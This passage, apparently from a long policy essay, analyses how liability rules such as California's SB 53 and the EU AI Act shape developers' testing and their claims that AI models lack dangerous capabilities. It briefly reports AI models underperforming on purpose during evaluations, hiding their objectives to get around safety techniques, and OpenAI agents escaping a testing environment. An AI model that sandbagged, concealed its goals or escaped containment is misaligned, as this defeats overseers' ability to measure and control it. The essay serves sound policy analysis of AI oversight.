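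Henry's result depends on readers knowing how much testing to expect. Readers of a system card may not know whether six tests is a lot or a little, so a developer can take advantage by running only a few. It can also choose ones that are easy to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who pick their own pass/fail tests choose ones that are too easy to pass, and that a regulator can make prices more informative by setting a minimum standard. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who learns in secret and can prove only certain things to a receiver. If the best available message proves a 50% chance of good news, the sender gathers just enough evidence to reach 50%, even though the receiver would value more. A developer whose framework counts one benchmark score as a pass has a similar reason to stop testing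 once it has that score.

### What testing do the statutes compel?

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, so it chooses which tests to run, how much elicitation to do and what counts as a pass. It must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can use none and report that.

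The advocacy group ARI, in a brief against using SB 53 as a federal standard, objects that the law sets no minimum quality for these commitments and provides no systematic way to verify them. In its view, a company could write that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That is probably an exaggeration, since the framework must address thresholds and assessments, but a framework that required one short benchmark might well comply. A developer can also change inconvenient promises if it publishes the new version with a justification. A developer that promises more testing has more ways to break the law, so the duty to comply gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

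Older product-safety rules are more specific. Polinsky and Shavell cite a US rule that bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. Such rules stop firms from skipping the test, but they also set the point where firms may stop looking. A fixed rule for AI would need to specify the tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning to test with, and would go out of date much faster than a rule about brakes.

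The EU AI Act sets a flexible standard instead. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. Signatories to the EU's more detailed code of practice for these providers promise elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and at least matches what the relevant attackers could do. Signing is voluntary, but the code is one way to show compliance with the Act. The provider still runs the tests, but the Commission can judge whether they were thorough enough, and the provider can't lower the standard by rewriting its own framework.

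In California, a court would judge the depth of testing mainly through the good-faith exception, which requires a statement to have been "reasonable under the circumstances". As in the second row of the table, denying a capability after shallow testing is therefore risky. The court could look at published guidance on what such a denial needs. For instance, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) requires an argument based on missing capabilities to account for models that underperform on purpose and for gains from later training and tools. But the exception matters only if the developer makes a claim, and a developer that accurately reports a few shallow tests and claims nothing more has made no false statement.

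The reasonableness rule also does little to encourage testing after release. Since later evidence doesn't make a reasonable claim unreasonable, the developer incurs no liability under SB 53 for skipping a new test in the second year, as long as it doesn't repeat the claim. Running the test costs 6.4 in the example, and finding the capability might oblige the developer to correct the old claim. The developer therefore has an incentive again not to test, just as new tools make testing more useful. SB 53's regular summaries of risk from internal use reduce the problem for models that the developer still uses itself, though their content depends on the assessments it chooses to make.

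Even regular testing can be mostly for show. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) suggests checking whether the tests that firms or governments pay for would be expected to reduce errors or delays in detecting danger. If not, the incentives may be rewarding poor audits. The paper leaves this question open and doesn't apply the check to any developer.

### Wilful blindness

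A law that punishes only knowing falsehoods can still cover some developers that avoided learning the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. The Court required both that the company believed there was a high probability that a patent existed and that it took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so ignoring a known risk would not have been enough.

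A developer that sees a 20% chance of a capability and decides against an expensive test would not meet this standard. The case would be stronger if a model's scores rose steadily during fine-tuning and a manager stopped the run because the model was about to cross the threshold. It would also be stronger if a developer hired outside experts but gave them a version that refused dangerous questions, knowing that an unrestricted version would probably succeed. Like the lawyer in *Global-Tech*, those experts would report no problem because their client had withheld what they needed.

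The doctrine of wilful blindness was developed for criminal and patent law, and a court might not apply it in the same way to an absence claim. Proving what the manager believed would also take internal messages. Suppose early results had raised the chance of the capability to 80%. Finishing the test would cost 22.6 on average, and abandoning it would cost 40 if courts always found wilful blindness when the capability surfaced. Courts would have to find it in about 57% of those cases for finishing the test to be cheaper. Recklessness, which is enough under Rule 10b-5, covers more conduct. A developer that ignored obvious signs could be reckless even if it had not deliberately kept itself ignorant. In *Ingham*, Johnson & Johnson's avoidance of more accurate asbestos tests counted against it, and the plaintiffs did not have to show that each denial was a lie.

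### Lawyers and outside evaluators

A developer might still run the test but have its lawyers commission it, to try to keep the result secret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability, and that investigators' findings are kept secret so that they can't become evidence of negligence. It predicts the same in AI. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with another industry rather than evidence about how AI developers handle their tests.

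Legal privilege would give a developer only limited protection. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. A tester could refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer, but she would still have to answer a question about whether the model designed a pathogen. Courts also protect documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation, but not those it would have produced anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had directed the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. Tests before a model's release look even more like ordinary business than that report did.

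A developer that relies on the good-faith exception has to show the court its testing to establish that its claim was reasonable. Courts generally don't let a party use the favourable parts of a privileged record while withholding the rest, so to keep an alarming test privileged, a developer would have to give up much of its best defence. SB 53 also has no exception that lets a developer leave a required assessment out of its published summary merely because a lawyer ordered the assessment.

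Outside evaluators create knowledge that the developer can't fully control. A developer worried about liability could keep them out, give them little time or withhold the most useful version of the model. But competition can explain short evaluations at least as well as fear of liability does. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, used only simple scaffolding, and expected that more elicitation would produce better performance. Florida alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of evaluation of GPT-4o into a week because it was racing Google, and GPT-4o was released before SB 53 existed.

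Developers report varying amounts of elicitation. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. Those tests, like Anthropic's elicitation of Mythos 5.1, were much more thorough than a single plain benchmark run, and both companies did them even though finding the capability would have hurt them. Readers of such reports should also want to know why the testers stopped when they did, since Brocas and Carrillo's model shows how much a developer can gain just by choosing when to stop.

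### Reasons to test anyway

Developers have many reasons, unrelated to absence claims, to learn what their models can do. They use their models on their own systems, and after OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment in July 2026, no company could sensibly assume that its models' hacking ability threatens only others. Customers ask what an agent might do inside their networks. Developers also want to find skills they can sell, and a model that can find flaws in a customer's software can also find them in a victim's. If such benefits are worth more than 6.4 to the developer in the example, it tests even under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods.

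Developers have also published findings that hurt their own interests, such as OpenAI's on Astra and Anthropic's on CB-1. A company trying to stay ignorant would not have run the tests behind them. But these cases don't show which other tests a developer considered and dropped, and outsiders rarely hear about those.

Developers also have stronger commercial reasons to test for some dangerous capabilities than for others. The reasons are strong for hacking, which is close to a skill that customers pay for. They are weaker for testing whether a model helps novices make a biological virus, because such a trial is slow and expensive and produces nothing the developer could sell. They are weakest for an old model whose customers have moved to its successor, especially if the old model's weights are public and anyone can keep improving it.

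## Does the evidence show that liability makes safety statements vaguer?

Most of the evidence about how liability affects wording comes from company earnings forecasts. A company can forecast a profit of $1.20 a share, give a range of $1.10 to $1.30, or say only that the quarter looks difficult. The more definite the forecast, the more easily later events can contradict it, and the same is true of claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Researchers can check a forecast once the company reports its earnings, but they may never learn whether a model lacked the capability.

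### Earnings forecasts and lawsuits

In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, Skinner (1994) studied the earnings statements that a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies volunteered from 1981 to 1990. The companies made about one such statement for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. Good news usually came as a figure or range for the year's earnings per share, and bad news as a statement in words about the current quarter. Companies gave advance warning of about a quarter of their large disappointments, but of less than a tenth of their other results. Fear of lawsuits could explain the warnings, since investors find it harder to sue a company that has warned them. But Skinner did not compare companies under different laws, so the vague wording of bad news may have another cause, such as managers not knowing the final figure midway through a quarter.

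Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after a 1995 law created a safe harbor for forecasts. After the law passed, more of the companies issued earnings or sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies with a higher risk of being sued, and the forecasts were about as accurate as before. An earlier version of the study, which according to Newswise covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, also found some evidence that forecasts became more precise. These results suggest that the threat of lawsuits had been discouraging forecasts. However, every company gained the protection at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

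Companies also seem to say less after being sued. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, a company was less likely to hold a conference call about its earnings or to issue a forecast. The forecasts it did issue were shorter-term, less often included numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the companies had not become worse at predicting their earnings. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that lawsuits encourage companies to cut back on statements they might later be held accountable for.

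This is the closest thing to direct evidence of hedging, but companies that get sued are not typical. A lawsuit usually follows a collapse in the share price, which gives managers other reasons to be careful. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that the fall in precision looked robust but questioned how much anyone could learn from it.

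Wording also seems to affect who gets sued. Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011), in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, used word lists to measure how optimistic companies' earnings announcements were. They compared 165 companies that investors had sued with 165 comparable companies that had similar declines but were not sued. The sued companies had been unusually optimistic, and investors cited the more optimistic statements in their complaints. Posner, in *Academic Research Shows that Excessive Optimism Can Backfire*, cites a press report that overly optimistic companies were 75% more likely to be sued after their shares did badly. Some of that difference may come from managers who sounded optimistic because they were hiding something, and toning down their language would not have protected them.

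According to The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012), the researchers thought managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk". Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, reported their suggestion that managers balance good news with less favourable statements. Following this advice makes a company's statements more informative if it adds unfavourable facts, but not if it only removes adjectives.

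Liability can make warnings clearer. Under the 1995 safe harbor, a company gains from writing warnings that a court will take seriously. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits published more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year and wrote it more readably. Companies added warnings when their risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. If AI developers behave the same way, a hedge that a lawyer adds to one system card may remain in later cards after the reason for it has gone.

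Companies also respond to the details of case law. *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk* examined earnings restatements around a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that required investors to link their losses to the revelation of bad news. It reports that some managers adapted by releasing bad news together with other news, which made the effect of the bad news on the share price harder to isolate.

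### Two studies with opposite results

The best-designed studies compare companies that a legal change affected with companies that it didn't, and they disagree.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied laws that made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission first, which boards usually refuse. Earlier research found that the number of these suits then fell by a third. The study compared companies incorporated in these states with companies incorporated in states that had not passed such a law.

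Companies disclosed more after the threat of derivative lawsuits fell. The frequency of their earnings forecasts rose by about 12% on the study's logarithmic scale, or 29% more forecasts for an average company. The section of the annual report in which managers discuss results grew by about 7%, and voluntary filings rose by about 8%. The forecasts also became more precise. The increase was concentrated among companies with a high risk of derivative lawsuits and those in industries where results are hard to predict. AI developers resemble the second group because they too are unsure of the truth, and managers in that position have the most reason to fear being judged in hindsight.

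Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure: Evidence from Legal Changes*. They studied three legal events that changed companies' risk of being sued, again with a comparison group. Companies issued fewer forecasts when their risk fell and more when it rose, mainly because they changed how often they forecast bad news. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*. They studied a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, which limited Rule 10b-5 to transactions in the United States. After the decision, foreign companies with shares traded both in the United States and abroad faced smaller lawsuits and voluntarily disclosed less.

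Part of the explanation is that investors can sue over a statement that proves wrong or a warning that comes too late. Suppose a manager who expects a poor quarter has a 15% chance of being sued if she stays silent and 5% if she warns investors. A manager who expects a good quarter has a 1% chance if he stays silent and 4% if he forecasts it. If the cost of a lawsuit rises from 10 to 100, the expected legal savings from the warning rise from 1 to 10, and the expected legal cost of the good forecast rises from 0.3 to 3. Liability then encourages managers to disclose bad news and discourages them from forecasting good news, so the overall effect a study finds depends on which kind of news it mostly covers.

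This only partly resolves the conflict, because Bourveau and colleagues found that forecasts of good and bad news rose by similar amounts when the risk of lawsuits fell. They think part of the increase was indirect, because shareholders who could no longer easily discipline managers in court wanted more information instead. The effect was strongest where ownership was spread among many institutions. Evidence from derivative suits may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of laws that directly punish false statements. Schantl and Wagenhofer, who offer a theory to reconcile the US results, call the question "a contentious issue in accounting research".

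A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is good news for its developer, and most of these studies suggest that liability discourages confident statements of good news. They provide much less evidence on whether liability would encourage a developer to announce that a model is dangerous. Silence about a bad quarter is legally risky because the results come out within months and the share price falls, but a dangerous capability may stay hidden for years.

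### Vague messages in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can hold the truth fixed and change only what people may say about it. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) had pairs of participants decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the first player, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. When it was intermediate, both players did better if both contributed than if neither did, but each would gain by letting the other contribute alone. The leader therefore wanted the second player to think the value was high.

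When leaders had to name an exact value, they often lied by exaggerating intermediate ones. When they could also send vague messages, they used them for intermediate values but not for high ones. A vague message therefore revealed the truth to anyone who noticed the pattern, but the second players mostly ignored the messages and did not seem to realise what vagueness meant. There was no fine for lying, so any reluctance to lie came from the leaders themselves.

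Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017) added a penalty for lying in *Evasive lying in strategic communication*. A sender who knew the truth could report it or lie, and in some versions could also pretend not to know. The pretence was believable because some senders really didn't know. The penalty made senders more truthful when they could not feign ignorance. When they could, many did so instead of lying outright, and the penalty no longer increased truth-telling.

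This is the best experimental support for the worry about "cannot rule out". A developer that knows its model has a capability can use the phrase to appear unsure, and a law that punishes only false statements of fact may encourage it to. But the experiment doesn't show that an actual developer's hedge is evasive, since the developer may really be unsure.

Senders can also hide bad news under excess detail. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report a number truthfully but let them present it as a long sum. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made mistakes with them. A law that demands accuracy might therefore produce longer system cards that are no easier to understand. All three experiments used small stakes and ordinary participants, with no lawyers, reputations or repeat customers, so they show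 that these reactions are possible but not how large they would be at an AI company.

### From "lacks" to "cannot rule out"

AI developers' wording about biology changed quickly in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, later explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) records that three other developers followed within about three months.

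| Developer | Model it still said lacked dangerous biology capabilities | First model it said might have them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) |
| xAI | Not listed | Grok 4 (released July, announcement in August 2025) |

The simplest explanation is that the models got better. One test asks virologists to solve laboratory problems within their own specialities. Anthropic reported that Claude's score on this test rose within a year from below that of world-class experts to comfortably above it. The company's trials of weapons planning also suggested that its models had improved.

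The timing also counts against SB 53 as the cause. California's governor signed it in late September 2025, after all four developers had changed their wording. Legislators added its reporting duties to the bill only in July, two months after Anthropic's statement about Opus 4. Consumer-protection law and Rule 10b-5 can't by themselves explain why the wording changed when it did, because they applied just as much when developers were making firm denials.

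Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' test reports had never supported their earlier claims, and that they had certainly not shown that Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro lacked dangerous capabilities. If that is right, the earlier claims were too strong, and "cannot rule out" was a correction. A study that counted only firm and hedged sentences would record the correction as a loss of information, even though it informed readers more accurately.

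After the change, developers had to persuade readers that their safeguards worked, and some of those claims were vaguer than the old denials. Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable outline of their plans and decent evidence. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards against misuse, and xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were. All four were subject to much the same US law, so their own choices about what to publish probably explain more of this vagueness than liability does.

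Firm denials also continued after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic made its flat claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and novices in February 2026, and it claimed that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 eight months after the law came into force. The law may have made developers more cautious, but it hasn't stopped one of the largest from making claims that a later discovery could contradict.

OpenAI's statement about Astra followed the pattern of 2025, this time for hacking. OpenAI published its "cannot rule out" statement on August 7, 2026, the day after it reached that conclusion and within days of the tests. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, called this "erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By September 1, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had replaced the hedge with a statement that the model met the Critical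 threshold. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it.

The company hedged for 25 days, then made a firm statement that required stronger safeguards and helped delay a product. We would expect this from a company reporting its uncertainty as it tested. But it is weaker evidence against a liability effect than it looks, because a statement that a model is dangerous carries little risk of being proved false. A more revealing case would be a developer that hedged, tested further, found the capability absent and then had to decide whether to say so firmly.

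### What lawyers recommend

The most direct evidence that law might affect wording is *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), an article by three partners at the law firm Cooley. They warn that investors and regulators can compare the reports required by the new AI laws with a company's other statements. For public statements, they call it "the safer course" to use "plain, nontechnical language" that a court is less likely to measure against a legal or industry definition. They also recommend searching statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim.

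Their main example is a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, *Shamoon v. GM*. Investors sued in December 2023, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term the engineering body SAE defines in its standard for automated driving. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan rejected the claims over "fully driverless" but let the claims over "Level 4" proceed, because the SAE definition gave it something to measure the statements against.

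The ruling supports vagueness less than the advice suggests, although a developer could conclude that "our models are built responsibly" is safer than "our model is below the CB-2 threshold". The court reasoned that investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which is a definite claim that anyone could check by looking inside. Also, SAE wrote the definition of Level 4, while AI developers write their own thresholds and can argue about what they mean. OpenAI did this in the Midas Project dispute when it called its framework's wording ambiguous.

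The rest of the advice would make claims more accurate. Pao and colleagues tell companies to record the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, and to use each term in the same sense for regulators, investors and the public. A developer that took out "all" and "every" and named the tests it had run would be replacing an unqualified claim with one limited to those tests. Large developers couldn't remove technical terms everywhere, because SB 53 requires their frameworks to describe their thresholds. The advice is likely to have most effect on press releases, interviews and investor presentations.

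It is also only advice, and no public evidence shows that a developer rewrote an absence claim because of it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists lawyers from Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, not Cooley.

### How Anthropic words its risks for investors

The risk factors in Anthropic's filing mostly describe what could happen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes warnings that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Ortutay reports a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to adopt adequate safety measures. Such warnings, like non-committal claims, remain true whether or not the harm happens.

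Other passages describe the present and are more informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic also says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its safety research. These admissions fit Nelson and Pritchard's finding that legal risk can produce fuller warnings. They also help investors judge how far to trust the tests behind an absence claim, which the claim alone does not show.

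Legal risk doesn't explain all of the wording. A company worried only about lawsuits would describe its dangers as forcefully as it could, yet Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. This marketing motive works against the legal one. The section's length also isn't unique to companies with Anthropic's kind of safety concerns. In Mills's comparison of technology offerings, the next longest section, at about 50,400 words, was from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum.

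### How to separate the law from the models

A researcher could compare system cards from before and after January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Raters who didn't know a card's date or developer would place each absence claim on the ladder of wordings and note whether it stated the comparison, how hard the developer tried to elicit the capability, and the level of capability it denied. The researcher would need to analyze cards from the last three months of 2025 separately, since developers already knew the law was coming.

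The study would also have to compare models of similar ability, because flagship models from 2026 are much more capable than those from early 2025. A small 2026 model, for example, may score about the same as a 2025 flagship on an outside test of virology or hacking. If developers hedge only because capabilities have risen, the model cards for these two should be about equally firm. If they hedge because of the law, the newer card should be vaguer, and developers should hedge even about models far below any threshold.

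Better tests and changed frameworks could also affect the later cards, so the researcher would need a comparison group. SB 53 provides a rough one, because its fines apply only to large developers. Suppose the share of cards with firm claims fell from 60% to 30% among large developers and from 60% to 45% among smaller ones. The estimated effect of the fines would be the additional 15-point fall among large developers.

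With 30 cards in each of the four groups, however, the 95% confidence interval around those 15 points would extend about 35 points either way, so the study could not distinguish a large effect from no effect. Narrowing the interval to 15 points either way would take about 160 cards per group, far more than the few frontier companies publish. The study would need even more because cards from the same company often reuse the same sentences and so are not independent.

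Drafts would reveal more. If the testers wrote that a model could not do something, and the company wrote in the published model card only that it had found no evidence that the model could, a researcher could compare the two versions. Both would describe the same model and the same test results, and the dates and comments might show whether a lawyer, a scientist or a press officer asked for the change. But developers don't publish their drafts, and in a lawsuit they would probably claim legal privilege over the lawyers' comments.

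## Which rules and wordings would keep absence claims both honest and informative?

Take the flat claim "the model does not give novices meaningful uplift in making a virus". Suppose its developer had run a trial with the same design and results as the one by Hong and colleagues, but on this model alone. With the remaining details invented, a scoped version could read:

> For eight weeks from February 2, 2026, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Of these, 77 had the internet, the model with its safety filters off, and two hours of training in how to use it. The other 76 had only the internet. We did not fine-tune the model. Four people with the model and five without it completed all three tasks, a ratio of success rates of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Before the trial, we decided that a tripling of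 the success rate would concern us. The trial does not rule out a doubling. This statement is dated May 1, 2026. We will revise it within 14 days of learning of contrary evidence, before we offer fine-tuning or release the weights, and by May 1, 2027 at the latest.

| Part | What it adds for a reader | Exposure it removes | Exposure it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and comparison | The result is about beginners who already have the internet | An expert's success would not contradict it | False if some participants were trained biologists |
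| Task | Which steps the trial covered | Success at another task, such as making a toxin | Misleading if the developer knew that the model helps most with steps it left out |
| Elicitation effort | How hard anyone tried | Success after fine-tuning | False if some filters were on; misleading if the developer knew of a much stronger method |
| Result, interval and threshold | Which effects remain possible | A later trial that finds a doubling | False if the developer dropped awkward participants or chose the threshold afterwards |
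| Date | Which tools existed | Methods that people invent later | Little, until the developer repeats the claim |
| Revision events | When to stop relying on the claim | The argument that the claim had no expiry date | A missed revision breaks a promise |

Nearly all the new exposure concerns facts the developer controls, so the developer can avoid liability by running the trial as described and reporting it accurately. The revision events differ because they bind the developer in future. Some courts recognise a duty to update when a company has made a continuing commitment, and a promise to revise could count as one.

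Developers can take the events from existing proposals. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows further training up to 10% of the computing used to pre-train the model, and a developer that exceeds this limit needs a new safety case. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require a new public report when a developer releases a model's weights or adds a feature such as fine-tuning, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that an auditor's findings lapse automatically once their stated assumptions no longer hold.

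### A safe harbor for documented testing

SB 53's good-faith exception protects reasonable claims, but a developer can't be sure what a judge will find reasonable, and the exception probably doesn't help under other laws. Legislators could write a safe harbor with fixed conditions. It would protect a developer that had tested a version of the model without safeguards, chosen its threshold beforehand, kept a log of every attempt and claimed no more than the tests covered.

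The 1995 safe harbor for company forecasts is an example of what to avoid. Several federal appeals courts have read it to protect even a forecast that the company knew was false, if the warnings were good enough. Critics complain that this rewards boilerplate, since lawyers can copy last year's warnings with almost no effort. They are only partly right, because in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004) the federal appeals court in Chicago let a suit proceed partly because the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits updated their warnings more.

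A safe harbor for absence claims should depend on the testing the developer did, because testing is much harder to copy than a paragraph of warnings. It should never protect a claim the developer knew was false.

No legislature appears to have tried a safe harbor limited to developers' statements, and the nearest proposals protect developers from liability for harm instead. Under a plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which *Liability for misuse of models* summarises, a private body would certify developers that met its safety standards. Certified developers would be immune from injury suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California's SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill's backers planned a revised version after it stalled, but Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI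 Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says that it failed. A safe harbor limited to statements would protect the public better than these proposals, because people injured by a model could still sue.

Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. A safe harbor for absence claims could do the same. If the statute listed five kinds of elicitation, developers would have little reason to try a sixth, even if their own engineers thought it would work better. Legislators could deny protection to a developer that knew of a much stronger method and didn't use it. That exception would bring back some of the uncertainty the safe harbor was meant to remove, but without the exception the law would protect developers that knowingly used weak methods, which is like testing talc with an insensitive instrument.

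### A deadline for corrections

Securities law gives a company a reasonable time to correct a false statement, and SB 53 has no express deadline. A statute could instead give developers 14 days to correct a published claim after they learn of a finding that contradicts it.

The FRONTIER Act would set a timetable of this kind, though not for system cards. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and report to the Department of Commerce on the verifier's assessments. If a newly discovered capability made a report inaccurate, the verifier would have seven days to tell the department. The developer would then have seven days to tell the verifier what it planned to do and 21 days to respond to the department. The bill would also require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but discovering that a model can do something dangerous would not alone meet its definition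 of an incident.

A correction deadline would matter especially under this bill because it bans false statements in public reports only when the developer knows they are false. By itself, that ban rewards developers for staying ignorant. But a developer can no longer claim ignorance once an outsider has sent it convincing evidence. The bill's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If the same fine applied to late corrections, a developer that waited 60 days past the deadline could be fined $60 million.

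However, a duty triggered by knowledge gives developers another reason not to run new tests on old models. Counting the deadline from when the developer receives a credible outside report would help, but only where outsiders are looking for the capability. The parties would also disagree about what counts as a contrary finding, as Johnson & Johnson and the FDA did over asbestos. A developer should be able to meet the deadline by saying that it has received contrary evidence and is checking it. If attackers could learn what to try even from that notice, the developer could inform the regulator first and the public once safeguards are in place, much as software companies do with security flaws.

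### Reporting standards

STREAM is the most detailed standard for reporting the kind of test on which absence claims about weapons often rest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which attacker and capability the test is about, an example question, and which scores would show that the capability is present or absent.
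- **Test construction:** how many questions there are, how graders mark the answers and how far they agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools, computing limits and fine-tuning they used.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test and how much time they had, or why there is no human comparison.
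- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how much the model might improve in the next three to six months, how long staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed.

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Several criteria require information that an unqualified claim of absence leaves out. In one of the standard's example answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more testing.

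*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it tallied, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7, which included full details of elicitation and the findings that would have falsified the conclusion. Even the best-reported single test for each model met fewer criteria, at least partly meeting 11 of the 20 applicable for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

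Some of the missing details would have changed a reader's impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version with one right answer per question. The equal scores suggest no progress, but on the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

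The three reports came out before STREAM, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't show whether the standard improves reporting. Its three authors had also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to judge in detail how the new transparency laws affect risk management, and the same is true of voluntary standards.

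STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a system for tracking how completely developers report their tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of rigour. Longer reports also may not help ordinary readers. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, suggests testing whether readers of short and long versions can spot unsupported claims. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, apart from some preliminary guidance on trials like the one in the rewritten claim.

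### Who answers for an evaluator's mistake?

An outside evaluator could certify that a developer tested as hard as it said. This is easier to support than a certificate that the capability is absent, which would have the same weakness as the developer's own claim. For example, an evaluator can use logs and interviews to check that testers had an unrestricted model for six weeks.

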